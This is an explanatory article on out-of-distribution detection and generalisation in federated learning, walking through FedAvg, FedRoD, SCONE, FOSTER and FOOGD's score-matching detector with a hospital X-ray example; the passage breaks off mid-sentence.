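# Out-of-distribution detection and generalisation together in federated learning

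## Why federated models meet two kinds of unfamiliar input

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate clients, without collecting the data in one place. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting parameters to a central server, which merges them into a shared model. A client may be a phone or a whole organisation. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard among the products that already used the method, and the mining of health records among the proposed uses. Once such a model is in use, some of its inputs will be unlike the training data, or out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD generalisation is the ability to classify inputs correctly when they look different from the training data but belong to the same classes. OOD detection is the ability to recognise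 inputs that belong to none of those classes, so that the model can leave them unclassified.

Suppose five hospitals train a shared classifier for chest X-rays with four labels: healthy, pneumonia, tuberculosis and collapsed lung. A year later, one of them buys a new scanner that produces images with a different contrast. That same winter, patients arrive with a fungal lung infection, for which the classifier has no label. The classifier should still label pneumonia as pneumonia in the new scanner's images. But all four labels are wrong for the fungal infection, so the classifier should refuse to label those images and pass them to a doctor.

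### How the clients train one model

The standard training method is FedAvg, short for federated averaging, which goes back to McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. At the start of a round the server holds the current parameters w, picks a random share of the clients and sends them w. Client k, with nₖ examples, runs ordinary stochastic gradient descent on its own data for a few passes and ends up with altered parameters wₖ, which it returns. The server then takes the weighted average

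w ← Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ,

where n is the sum of the nₖ over the round's clients, and the next round starts from the new w. If every client took one gradient step on all of its data, the average would be the same as one step on the pooled data. Taking many local steps between exchanges saves communication: McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with one synchronised step per round.

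Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not always give a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on separate sets of 600 images. Their average was useless when the two had started from different random parameters, but it had a lower loss on the full training set than either classifier when they had started from the same ones. FedAvg relies on this shared starting point, since all clients begin each round from a common w.

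Averaging parameters is easiest to justify when each client's data resemble a random draw from the pooled data, which is the independent and identically distributed (IID) case. Real clients' data are usually non-IID. For example, one hospital may treat many tuberculosis patients and another almost none. Local training then moves the parameters in different directions, and the average may not work very well for any client.

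Researchers usually simulate this problem by dividing a public image dataset among clients, using random class proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) drew a mix of classes for each of 100 clients and gave each client 500 images in those proportions from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The distribution's parameter α controls how much the mixes differ. As α approaches infinity, all clients get the same mix, and as it approaches zero, each client holds a single class. With five clients per round and one local pass over the data, FedAvg's accuracy fell to around 35% when the mixes differed most, compared with 86% for a model trained on the pooled data. Server momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into the next one, kept accuracy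 above 75%.

*Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) describes the split as common practice and treats α = 0.5 as severe, and *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) uses the same value for medical images. Values of α are not always comparable between papers. Hsu and colleagues multiply α by the overall class proportions, so with ten equally common classes their α = 5 corresponds to 0.5 in *Rethinking LoRA*. A more serious limitation is that the split varies which classes a client holds but not how those classes look, so it imitates hospitals with different patients but not hospitals with different scanners.

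### A shared classifier and a personal one

If clients differ, a single model may be a poor compromise. In personalised federated learning, each client also keeps parameters of its own. *On Bridging Generic and Personalized Federated Learning for Image Classification* (Chen and Chao, 2021) presents FedRoD, which keeps the shared model and the personal one side by side. A feature extractor turns the image into a vector z. A generic classifier G, common to all clients, computes a score for each class from z. A personal classifier Pₘ, which stays on client m, computes a correction to these scores. The generic prediction uses G(z), and the personal prediction uses G(z) + Pₘ(z).

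The two classifiers have different training losses. Pₘ minimises the ordinary loss on the client's data, so it learns that tuberculosis is rare at this hospital. The feature extractor and G minimise a balanced loss, which for an image of class y is

−log [ N(y) · exp g(y) / Σ N(c) · exp g(c) ],

where g(c) is the score for class c, N(c) is the client's number of training images of that class, and the sum runs over all classes. A rare class enters with a small N, so the network has to give it a higher score to reach the same loss. A class with no images at the client drops out of the sum, which means that training there does not push its score down. The server averages the feature extractor and G as in FedAvg.

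On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and α = 0.3, FedAvg's shared model classified 68.6% of a balanced test set correctly, while the clients' local copies reached 85.1% on the clients' own class mixes. Balancing the loss without adding a personal classifier raised shared accuracy to 76.8% but lowered local accuracy to 76.1%. FedRoD, which does both, reached 76.9% and 86.4%. So the conflict between shared and local accuracy came largely from using one classifier for both.

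FedRoD does less for inputs that change after training. It sums the outputs of its two classifiers, and *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (2026) notes that FedRoD does not adjust their relative weight when the test distribution changes. If tuberculosis becomes common at a hospital where it used to be rare, FedRoD still applies the correction it learned when the disease was rare. Neither classifier has an output for the fungal infection.

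### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Here x is an input, y is its label and Y is the set of labels in training. The data follow a joint distribution p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x). In medical imaging, p(x) describes how common each image is, and p(y|x) describes how probable each diagnosis is for a given image.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) and Y stay the same. *Federated Learning under Covariate Shifts with Generalization Guarantees* (Ramezani-Kebrya, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition for every client. The new scanner is one cause, and a change of patients can be another. *A Comprehensive Survey of Federated Transfer Learning* (2024) gives the example of two hospitals whose patients differ in body mass index, a risk factor for diabetes, while the index has the same relation to the disease at both.

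Under semantic shift, the label set changes, because some inputs have a true label outside Y. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a shift in the labels also shifts p(x), since images of a new disease are also new images. The learned p(y|x) is no use for such an input, because it divides a total probability of 1 among four diagnoses, none of them correct.

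People often use the term "covariate shift" more loosely than its definition allows. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues correct for the shift by giving more weight to training images that are common at test time, which requires that every test image could have appeared in training. Images from a new scanner may not meet this requirement. Yang and colleagues still count changes of style and domain as covariate shift, and most experiments on OOD generalisation follow this wider usage. In those cases, the training data cannot confirm that p(y|x) has stayed the same, so the claim rests on human judgement, for example that a radiologist would give the same diagnosis.

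Other changes fit neither definition. *FLUX* (Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) also lists shifts in how common the known classes are and shifts in p(y|x), as when two hospitals label the same image differently. Neither is a reason for the model to refuse to classify an image, as an unknown disease would be.

Both shifts arrive together because nothing sorts the inputs before they reach the model. The hospital with the new scanner submits all its X-rays, including those showing pneumonia and those showing the fungal infection. The inputs fall into three groups: ordinary test data (IN), known classes with a changed appearance (IN-C), and unknown classes (OUT). An X-ray of the fungal infection from the new scanner has shifted in both ways, and it belongs to OUT because none of the model's labels is right for it. A system that rejects every unusual-looking image will reject pneumonia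 X-rays from the new scanner, while one that has learnt to ignore unusual appearance may also ignore the signs of the new disease.

### What federation adds

A company with all its data in one place can list the classes, estimate which inputs are common and look for gaps. In federated learning, no one can inspect all the data this way. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Federated Domain Generalization*, a survey of methods for unseen domains, that most earlier methods need central access to data from several sources at once, while a federated client has only its own data and tends to fit the model to that data.

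Federated learning makes it difficult to use outlier exposure, one of the best tools for detection. This method trains a model to be uncertain on a large sample of inputs from outside its classes. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Turning the Curse of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning into a Blessing*, argue that real outliers are hard or even impossible for clients with few resources to obtain. A client's own data are also usually too few to generate convincing artificial ones.

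Whether a class is unknown also depends on whose data it is compared with, because each client's label set is only part of the global one. If one of the five hospitals has never seen tuberculosis, a tuberculosis image is an outlier relative to that hospital's data. But the shared model has learned to recognise the disease from the other four hospitals' data, and rejecting the image would leave that knowledge unused. Only classes that no client trained on count as OUT for the federation. Data that is ordinary at one client can also stand in for outliers when training at another, and Yu and colleagues base their method on this.

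Generalisation also has two meanings here. The model may have to work at a hospital that took part in training but has since changed its scanner, or at a sixth hospital that never took part. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2023) distinguish differences between clients during training from the shift within a client at test time in *Is Heterogeneity Notorious?*. A method can handle one and fail on the other.

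In *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021) showed how to measure the loss at new clients. They set aside some clients entirely, for example 20%, and part of each remaining client's data. The out-of-sample gap is the rise in loss from the participating clients' training data to their held-out data. The participation gap is the further rise from that held-out data to the data of the clients that were set aside. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) still builds its theory on this division. Each participating client's held-out data come from the same distribution as its training data, so neither gap measures the change in loss when a participating hospital changes its scanner.

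Yuan and colleagues also compared two ways of dividing a collection of handwritten digits among clients. When each client was one writer, they found a clear participation gap. When they divided the digits by label with a Dirichlet distribution, the gap almost vanished, even though the clients' label mixes differed more. Handwriting differs between writers much as images differ between scanners, and the Dirichlet split mixes handwriting styles evenly across the clients. Good accuracy on unseen clients from such a split is therefore weak evidence that a model will work well at a sixth hospital with its own equipment.

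### Three errors in one objective

Liao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FOOGD*, wrote the two goals down as one problem for federated learning. Their own method recognises OUT inputs by estimating where the clients' data are dense. The problem itself does not depend on that choice. It asks for a classifier f and a detector g that minimise

Σₖ wₖ · [ ℓₖ(IN) + ℓₖ(IN-C) + ℓₖ(OUT) ],

where wₖ is client k's share of all the data. The term ℓₖ(IN) is the share of ordinary inputs that f misclassifies at client k, and ℓₖ(IN-C) is the same share for covariate-shifted inputs. The term ℓₖ(OUT) is the share of unknown-class inputs that g accepts as known. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FedSDWC*, take over the three parts and apply them both to clients that took part in training and to clients that did not.

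No client can compute the IN-C and OUT terms during training, because those inputs have not arrived yet, so every method has to minimise a substitute, such as the error on artificially altered images.

Another flaw in the objective is that it doesn't penalise g for refusing images of known classes. The IN and IN-C terms depend only on f, and the OUT term depends only on what g does with unknown classes. A detector that refused every image would therefore bring ℓₖ(OUT) to zero without increasing the other terms. If f correctly labels a pneumonia from the new scanner but g refuses the image, the result counts as a success under the objective, though the doctor gets no diagnosis.

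### Measuring detection

FPR95, the usual measure of detection, partly solves that problem by fixing how many ordinary inputs the detector must accept. The detector scores how suspect each input looks and accepts it if the score is below a threshold. If the threshold is set so that the detector accepts 950 of 1,000 IN images, and it then accepts 353 of 1,000 OUT images at the same threshold, FPR95 is 35.3%. A lower FPR95 is better.

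The other common measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random OUT input looks more suspect to the detector than a random IN input, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The 1,000 IN and 1,000 OUT images form a million pairs, and we can order some of them from the counts above. Each of the 647 refused OUT images looks more suspect than each of the 950 accepted IN images, which makes 614,650 pairs in the right order. Each of the 353 accepted OUT images looks less suspect than each of the 50 refused IN images, which makes 17,650 pairs in the wrong order. The remaining pairs could be in either order, so an FPR95 of 35.3% is compatible with any AUROC from about 61.5% to 98.2%, and it is useful to have both figures.

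Neither measure reflects how rare unknown classes are. If 100 of a hospital's next 10,000 X-rays show the fungal infection and the rest are IN, the same detector will refuse about 65 of the 100 and 495 of the other 9,900. Nearly nine in ten of the refused images would then belong to a known class. The measures also leave out IN-C images, and the threshold guarantees 95% acceptance only for images from the old scanner.

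The simplest detector needs no extra training. A classifier normally ends in a softmax, a function that turns the class scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and the detector rejects an input when the largest probability is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this largest value, the maximum softmax probability, as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. An X-ray with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 passes, and one with 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 probably does not.

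The raw probability is a poor guide to confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. But real digits tended to score even higher, and detection depends only on the order of the scores, so the AUROC was still 90%. It was 95% for a CIFAR-10 classifier with photographs of scenes as the OUT data. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called the method a general-purpose baseline that is not trivial to beat. Yu and colleagues used it as the test-time score of their federated detector in 2023.

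Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the top probability to find inputs of known classes that the classifier gets wrong, with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10. This is awkward for a system that has to generalise as well as detect. Pneumonia on the new scanner's images may get a low top probability because the image is hard to read, and the fungal infection may get one because no label fits. The hospital needs a diagnosis in the first case and a refusal in the second, but a low top probability doesn't show which case it is.

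## Two forerunners: SCONE for both goals on one machine, FOSTER for detection across clients

An ordinary classifier trains only on inputs that have a correct label, so nothing in its training lowers its top probability on inputs from unknown classes. Two methods from 2023, SCONE and FOSTER, start from outlier exposure and change how the model is trained. SCONE trains a model on one machine for both generalisation and detection, while FOSTER trains a federated model for detection alone.

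### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure adds a second term to the training loss. On labelled images of known classes, the classifier minimises the usual cross-entropy. On sample outliers, where no label is right, it minimises

log Σ exp h(c) − (1/C) · Σ h(c),

where h(c) is the score for class c, C is the number of classes and both sums run over all classes. This is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and a uniform distribution. With four classes, equal scores give a loss of log 4, or about 1.39, which is the minimum. Scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give 3.05. Training therefore pushes the top probability on outliers down towards 25%, where a threshold can catch it.

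Botschen (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, still counts outlier exposure among the most effective ways to improve detection. *GAFD-CC* (2025) notes that its success depends on how representative the outliers are, and that it can bias a model towards the kinds of outlier it saw in training. If the five hospitals used photographs of furniture as outliers, their classifier might become uncertain about furniture but stay confident about the fungal infection.

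Outliers collected where the model is deployed would be more representative, but they come mixed with known classes. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023), which introduced SCONE, tested outlier exposure using such a mixture as the outliers. It contained 40% ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 50% CIFAR-10 images with added noise and 10% photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Outlier exposure reached an FPR95 of 0.84% on house numbers, against 48.49% for the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier. But accuracy on noisy images fell from 75.05% to 37.61%, because training had also pushed the classifier towards giving every class an equal score on noisy images of cats and ships.

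### How SCONE uses an unsorted mixture

Such a mixture costs nothing to collect, since a model in use receives one every day. Bai and colleagues call it wild data and describe it as

p(wild) = (1 − π_c − π_s) · p(IN) + π_c · p(IN-C) + π_s · p(OUT),

where π_c and π_s are the shares of covariate-shifted and semantically shifted inputs. At the hospital with the new scanner, it would be the stream of incoming X-rays, which nobody has labelled or sorted. SCONE trains on this stream together with the original labelled data.

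Its detector uses the energy score,

E(x) = −log Σ exp f(c),

where f(c) is the classifier's score for class c. The detector refuses an input if E(x) is above zero. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, while the energy also depends on their level. Scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0 give the same probabilities as −6, −8, −8 and −8, but the first set has an energy of −2.34 and the second an energy of 5.66. A classifier can therefore mark an input as unknown by lowering all its scores together.

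SCONE extends WOODS, a method that Katz-Samuels and colleagues published in 2022 for mixtures of IN and OUT data. WOODS trains a model to refuse as much of the mixture as possible, with the constraints that it refuses only a small share of the labelled images and still classifies them well. These constraints also protect the IN part of the mixture, because it resembles the labelled images. They don't protect the OUT part, so its energy rises. They don't directly protect IN-C images either, which causes problems when the mixture also contains them.

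SCONE gives them indirect protection by tightening the first constraint. It minimises the share of the mixture with E(x) ≤ 0, subject to

- at most a share α of the labelled images having E(x) ≥ η, and
- at most a share τ of the labelled images being misclassified.

The energy margin η is negative. Setting η = 0 gives WOODS. This α is a tolerance, set to 5% in the experiments, and is unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter. In practice, Bai and colleagues replace these counts with smooth losses so that a neural network can train on them.

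A very low energy requires a high score for at least one class, and the second constraint ensures that this is the correct class. Images with similar features get similar scores, so a noisy image of a cat with features close to those of a clean one also gets a high score for "cat" and a low energy. The objective still pushes the model to refuse the noisy image, but the similar clean images have a stronger effect on its energy.

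Bai and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes. Let d be the difference between the two scores, and let the scores be d/2 and −d/2. Suppose that d changes by at most L per unit of distance between feature vectors, and that every IN-C image lies within a distance δ of a labelled image of its own class. If all labelled images meet both constraints and

η < −log 2 − Lδ/2,

then the model accepts every IN-C image and classifies it correctly. For example, with L = 2 and δ = 1, the bound is −1.69, so η = −2 is strict enough. An energy below −2 means that d is larger than 2.61 in absolute value at the labelled image. The step to the shifted image changes d by at most 2, which leaves at least 0.61 on the correct side. The energy there is at most −0.31, so the detector accepts the image.

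The bound on the energy does not depend on the shifted image's true class. If an X-ray of the fungal infection had features within δ of a pneumonia X-ray's, the same calculation would give it a negative energy and the label "pneumonia". The proof assumes that images of known classes stay close to the originals in feature space when their appearance changes. The method also needs unknown classes to lie further away, which the proof does not address.

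### What the margin gained and cost

In the main experiments, half of the CIFAR-10 training images kept their labels and the other half went into the mixture, in the proportions given above. These are the results for noisy images as IN-C and house numbers as OUT, in per cent:

| Margin η | IN accuracy | IN-C accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 94.86 | 52.76 | 2.11 |
| −2 | 95.00 | 58.47 | 3.19 |
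| −10 | 94.65 | 84.69 | 10.86 |
| −20 | 94.81 | 84.57 | 19.04 |
| −50 | 94.83 | 84.56 | 19.24 |

Moving from no margin to η = −10 raised accuracy on noisy images by 32 points, but the detector also missed about five times as many images of house numbers. The 32 points overstate the benefit because WOODS, which has no margin, had made the classifier less accurate on noisy images than an ordinary classifier that never saw the mixture. SCONE beat that ordinary classifier's 75.05% by just under 10 points.

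SCONE's detection was good but not always better than that of simpler methods. On house numbers, the best of six detectors applied to the ordinary classifier had an FPR95 of 12.89%, slightly worse than SCONE's. On cropped scenes from the LSUN dataset, the plain energy score had an FPR95 of 8.26% without wild data, compared with 10.23% for SCONE. On photographs of textures, a detector based on distances in feature space had 15.00%, compared with 37.15% for SCONE.

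The benefit also depended on the kind of shift. For images behind simulated frosted glass, the margin raised accuracy from 38.22% to 69.32%. For defocused images, accuracy barely changed, from 94.76% with WOODS to 94.86% with SCONE, but detection worsened, with FPR95 rising from 0.88% to 11.19%.

In all these runs, the test data had the same kind of corruption as the mixture and came from the mixture's OUT dataset. This setup fits a hospital whose new scanner has been running for some weeks, but the results are not evidence about a scanner that arrives next year.

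### Would SCONE work in federated learning?

Liao and colleagues called SCONE infeasible in federated learning because a consistent margin is hard to find when clients' data are non-IID and because the method needs outlier data. Their main comparison of nine methods does not include a federated SCONE, so these reasons are arguments rather than experimental findings.

The first reason is only partly right. Bai and colleagues' condition on η has no lower limit, so a margin strict enough for the client with the largest shift is strict enough for every client that uses the same classifier. A common margin can therefore exist, but clients with mild shifts would accept more unknown inputs than they need to. On CIFAR-10, tightening η from −10 to −50 raised FPR95 from 10.86% to 19.24% without improving accuracy.

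The margin can also be chosen without labels. Bai and colleagues track the share of unlabelled validation data that the detector rejects, and choose the value of η at which this share drops. Without a margin, the detector rejected 58.49%, close to the 60% of the mixture that was either IN-C or OUT. At η = −10, it rejected 17.30%. The same value also worked for mixtures with 10% to 90% noisy images. A client could run this check on its own inputs, but none of these experiments tested clients with different classes, the case that concerned Liao and colleagues.

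SCONE needs unlabelled inputs that include some unknown classes, but these don't have to be separated from the known ones. A federation has no such inputs before its model is in use, but every client has them afterwards. *FedBARE* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) trained a federated model on such mixtures. It gave 100 simulated clients unlabelled CIFAR-10 images of six known animal classes and four unknown vehicle classes, while the server held 40 labelled images of each animal class. Clients used the shared model's confident predictions as labels for their own training.

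In a diagnostic run with α = 0.3, ordinary retraining on the server's labelled images left the model confident enough to give 89% of the vehicles an animal label, while it gave confident and correct labels to only 61% of the animals. FedBARE adds two losses to the server's retraining after each round. One evens out how strongly each class output responds to images of the other classes, so that the model does not label most of the vehicles "cat", for instance. The other trains a separate detector for each class on artificial feature vectors around that class, at a distance set by its nearest neighbouring class. With α = 0.1, FedBARE reached an accuracy of 69.5% and an AUROC of 84.0%, compared with 68.2% and 52.2% for FedOpenMatch, an earlier method that Choi and colleagues reran in the same setting.

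Clients can train on unsorted mixtures without a clean set of outliers. FedBARE does not show whether this would work for SCONE, because FedBARE's labels are all at the server and its data have no covariate shift.

A third difficulty, which Liao and colleagues do not list, may be more serious. On one machine, the labelled data cover every known class, but a client in a federation may have no labels for some classes. Suppose a hospital has no labelled tuberculosis images but some of its incoming X-rays show the disease. SCONE's constraints would not protect those X-rays, so local training would raise their energy along with that of the fungal infection. After averaging, the shared model could become worse at detecting a disease it had learned to recognise from other hospitals' data.

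### How FOSTER makes outliers from other clients' classes

Yu and colleagues' method, FOSTER, deliberately trains each client to be uncertain about classes that it lacks and other clients have. *FedOS* (2022) had already described clients that add unknown classes to their local training to stabilise it on non-IID data. FOSTER adds a way to produce the outliers without moving any images between clients.

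The server already holds a global classifier, whose parameters contain information about every class. It uses this classifier to train a generator, a network that takes a class and random noise and outputs a feature vector. The server picks classes at random and adjusts the generator until the global classifier assigns the generated vectors to those classes. Given the class tuberculosis, the trained generator outputs a vector that the classifier treats as the features of a tuberculosis image. The server needs no X-rays for this, and the vectors are much smaller than images, so clients have little extra work.

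Each client downloads the generator and uses it to produce vectors for the classes missing from its own data. Many of these vectors would make poor outliers, because the generator often produces nearly identical ones and because they become too easy to tell from the client's own data as training moves the classes apart. The client therefore fits a Gaussian distribution to the vectors of each missing class and keeps only those with a low density, but not so low that they are noise. It can also request a mix of classes, for example with a weight of 0.8 on tuberculosis and small random weights on the others, which yields vectors closer to its own classes.

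The client then minimises the cross-entropy on its own images plus a multiple of the outlier-exposure loss on the vectors it kept. As printed in the paper, the outlier loss has the opposite sign on its first term and would fall without limit as all scores rose together, so it is probably a misprint of the standard loss above. Each client has a personal classifier on top of the shared feature extractor and uses the maximum softmax probability as its detector.

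### What FOSTER's experiments found

Yu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with three classes each. They tested each client on its own three classes and on OUT datasets of textures, scenes and other images. FOSTER's average AUROC was 90.9%. Without outlier training, the same federated model reached 88.3% with the same detector and 88.4% with the best alternative. Accuracy stayed at 94.3%. On CIFAR-100, with ten classes per client, FOSTER's AUROC was 89.5%, compared with 86.6% for the best alternative.

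The comparison with VOS supports borrowing classes from other clients. VOS, which makes artificial outliers from the edges of a client's own data, reached only 79.7% on CIFAR-10. FOSTER also did well on unknown classes that resemble known ones. With CIFAR-100 images as OUT data for a CIFAR-10 model, its AUROC was 89.5%, compared with 86.1% for the best alternative.

These gains are modest, and they depend on the density filter and the number of active clients. Without the filter, FOSTER's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 86.5%, below that of the model with no outlier training. Its lead over the best alternative was 4.5 points with 20 of the 100 clients active per round, but only 0.7 points with 50. In Liao and colleagues' later comparison on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1, FOSTER's AUROC was 77.4%, below the 81.0% of FedRoD, which does no outlier training.

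Only one experiment used clients whose images differed in style as well as in classes. Yu and colleagues gave 12 clients images from DomainNet, a dataset with six visual styles. FOSTER's lead in AUROC shrank to 0.9 points (69.6% against 68.7%), which they suggest is because information about a class carries over less consistently between styles. Each client was still tested on its own data, so the experiment does not measure how the model handles a style that is new to the client.

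### Two definitions of an unknown class

When FOSTER trains a client's model, it treats any class missing from that client's data as unknown, but a class is OUT for the federation only if no client has trained on it.

An example with three hospitals shows the difference. All three have X-rays of healthy lungs. Hospital A also has X-rays of pneumonia and tuberculosis, hospital B has pneumonia and collapsed lungs, and hospital C has tuberculosis and collapsed lungs. None has X-rays of the fungal infection.

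| The X-ray shows | Client's definition, at A | Client's definition, at B | Client's definition, at C | Federation's definition, at all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy lungs | known | known | known | known |
| Pneumonia | known | known | unknown | known |
| Tuberculosis | known | unknown | known | known |
| Collapsed lung | unknown | known | known | known |
| Fungal infection | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

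The two definitions give different results in three cases: a collapsed lung at A, tuberculosis at B and pneumonia at C. A new scanner would not change any entry, since both definitions depend on the disease and not on how the image looks.

The better definition depends on which classifier gives the answer. Hospital A's personal classifier has never trained on cases of collapsed lung, so any label it gave would probably be wrong, and refusing is safer. The shared model has learned the condition from hospitals B and C, so refusing would withhold a usable diagnosis.

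FOSTER's evaluation does not measure this drawback. Its accuracy figures cover only the classes that each client trained on, and its OUT datasets contain only classes that no client has, so both definitions give the same answer for all of these images. The evaluation does not test the three disputed cases, such as by showing hospital A images of collapsed lungs and counting the refusals. The fungal infection raises a different problem, because the generator can only produce classes from the federation's label set. FOSTER therefore never trains on anything like the infection, and relies on uncertainty about collapsed lungs carrying over to diseases that no client has seen.

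Other papers use similar terms differently. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbiased Training in Federated Open-world Semi-supervised Learning*, call a class unseen if it occurs only in unlabelled data. It is "locally unseen" if several clients hold examples of it and "globally unseen" if only one does. Even a "globally unseen" class is therefore present in a client's training data, and their system sorts its images into a new class instead of rejecting them. AUROCs for "unseen classes" in different papers may therefore measure different tasks.

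## FOOGD's detector: estimating the density of all clients' data with a score model

Liao and colleagues built FOOGD's detector to work without the artificial outliers that FOSTER relies on. It estimates where the features of known classes are common and refuses inputs whose features fall elsewhere. Each client uses SM3D, short for score matching with maximum mean discrepancy, to train a second network, the score model, on the features of its own data. The server merges the clients' score models into one.

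### Why FOOGD estimates a score

Let z be the feature vector of an input and p(z) the density of such vectors in the clients' data. A neural network can represent a density very flexibly as

p(z) = exp u(z) / Z,

where u(z) is the network's output and Z is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. To find Z, we would have to integrate exp u(z) over all possible feature vectors. With 128 features, even a grid of ten values per feature has 10¹²⁸ points.

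The score function avoids this integral. It is the gradient of the log density,

s(z) = ∇ log p(z) = ∇u(z),

and Z drops out because log Z is the same for every z. The score is a vector that points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1, it is μ − z. Two units above the mean it is −2, and at the mean it is 0.

FedGMM, an earlier federated method, instead assumes a simple shape for the density. It fits a mixture of Gaussians across the clients and rejects inputs that are improbable under it. Liao and colleagues object that this captures the data only roughly, whereas a score model needs no assumption about the shape.

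FOOGD fits the score model to features because an image has fewer features than pixels. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, while its feature vector may have 128. A smaller score model needs less computation to train and less bandwidth to send to the server. However, the score model then depends entirely on the feature extractor. If the extractor discards the part of an X-ray that distinguishes a fungal infection from pneumonia, no score model can recover it. The features also change as the extractor learns, so for each batch of images, FOOGD updates the score model with the extractor fixed and then the extractor with the score model fixed.

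### Learning the score by removing noise

The training data contain no correct scores for the model to learn from, so denoising score matching adds noise to the features and trains the model to point from the noisy features back towards the originals. Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the idea to Hyvärinen (2005) and Vincent (2011).

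The client takes a feature vector z, draws Gaussian noise v with variance 1 in each direction, and forms z̃ = z + σv. The parameter σ sets the strength of the noise. Given z, the noisy vector follows a Gaussian density centred on z, whose score at z̃ is

−(z̃ − z) / σ² = −v / σ.

The client knows v, so it can use this as the target. It trains the score model to minimise

ℓ(DSM) = ½ · E ‖s(z̃, σ) + v/σ‖²,

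where E stands for the average over features and noise.

Each target points to one original, but several originals could have produced the same noisy vector. Suppose that, in one dimension, the originals 0 and 1 are equally common and σ = 0.5. A noisy value of 0.25 came from 0 with probability 0.73 and from 1 with probability 0.27. The corresponding targets are −1 and 3, and the model minimises the squared error by outputting their weighted average, 0.08. This average equals the score of the noisy data's density at 0.25, and the same argument works for any distribution and any number of features.

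The model therefore learns the score of a slightly blurred density. As Mahmood and colleagues note, this score matches that of the original data only when the noise is minimal. But weak noise makes the targets vary widely. At σ = 0.1, each entry of −v/σ has a standard deviation of 10, so the model needs many examples to estimate the average.

### Checking the score model with samples

The noisy vectors stay close to the training features. If the data form separate clusters, the score model gets almost no training examples in the gaps between them, and its output there may be wrong. Liao and colleagues also expect problems when a client's data are sparse. They therefore draw samples from the model during training and compare them with the real features.

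The sampling method is Langevin sampling. It starts from a random Gaussian vector and repeats the step

zᵗ = zᵗ⁻¹ + (ε/2) · s(zᵗ⁻¹, σ) + √ε · wᵗ

Langevin dynamics draws samples from the score model by starting with a random vector z⁰ and applying the update zᵗ = zᵗ⁻¹ + (ε/2)s(zᵗ⁻¹) + √ε wᵗ T times, where s is the learned score, ε is the step size and wᵗ is fresh Gaussian noise. The score moves the vector towards denser regions, and the noise keeps the samples from all ending up at the peaks. For a standard Gaussian with ε = 0.1, a vector at z = 2 moves by −0.1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. With enough sufficiently small steps, the samples follow the density whose score the model has learned.

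The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples. It starts from a kernel, which measures how similar two vectors are:

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / h).

The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate that depends on the bandwidth h. Liao and colleagues print the kernel without the minus sign, which would make distant vectors the most similar. This is probably a misprint, since Liu and Wang's *Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2016), on which FOOGD builds, includes the sign. The bandwidth has to suit the data, because all vectors count as similar if h is very large and none do if it is very small. *Stein Variational Gradient Descent Without Gradient* (2018), which uses MMD to judge sample quality, bases h on the median distance between exact samples.

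If z and z′ are real features and g and g′ are generated ones, the MMD loss is

ℓ(MMD) = E k(z, z′) − 2 · E k(z, g) + E k(g, g′).

Suppose half of the real features are at −3 and half at 3, and h = 9. If all the generated features are at 0, the loss is 0.77. If they are all at 3, they miss the cluster at −3, and the loss is 0.49. The loss is zero when half of them are at −3 and half at 3.

SM3D trains the score model on a weighted sum of the two losses,

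(1 − λₘ) · ℓ(DSM) + λₘ · ℓ(MMD).

The MMD term cannot replace the denoising term, because many vector fields could carry random noise to the data in T steps, and most of them are not the score of the data's density. Only the denoising term ties the length of the vectors to the density, and FOOGD's detector uses that length.

Liao and colleagues illustrate the balance with a two-dimensional toy example. They trained score models with eight values of λₘ and compared the generated points with points from the target distribution. With λₘ = 0, the points were loosely scattered around the target. They matched it most closely at λₘ = 0.1. Larger values made the match worse, and the points eventually collapsed towards the target's mean.

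In the main experiments λₘ was 0.5. When Liao and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 1, the AUROC changed by only about 0.2 points. At λₘ = 1 the denoising term has no weight, so the quality of the density estimate seems to have had little effect on detection.

### What a small score norm can hide

FOOGD refuses an input if the norm of its score, ‖s(z)‖, exceeds a threshold. Since

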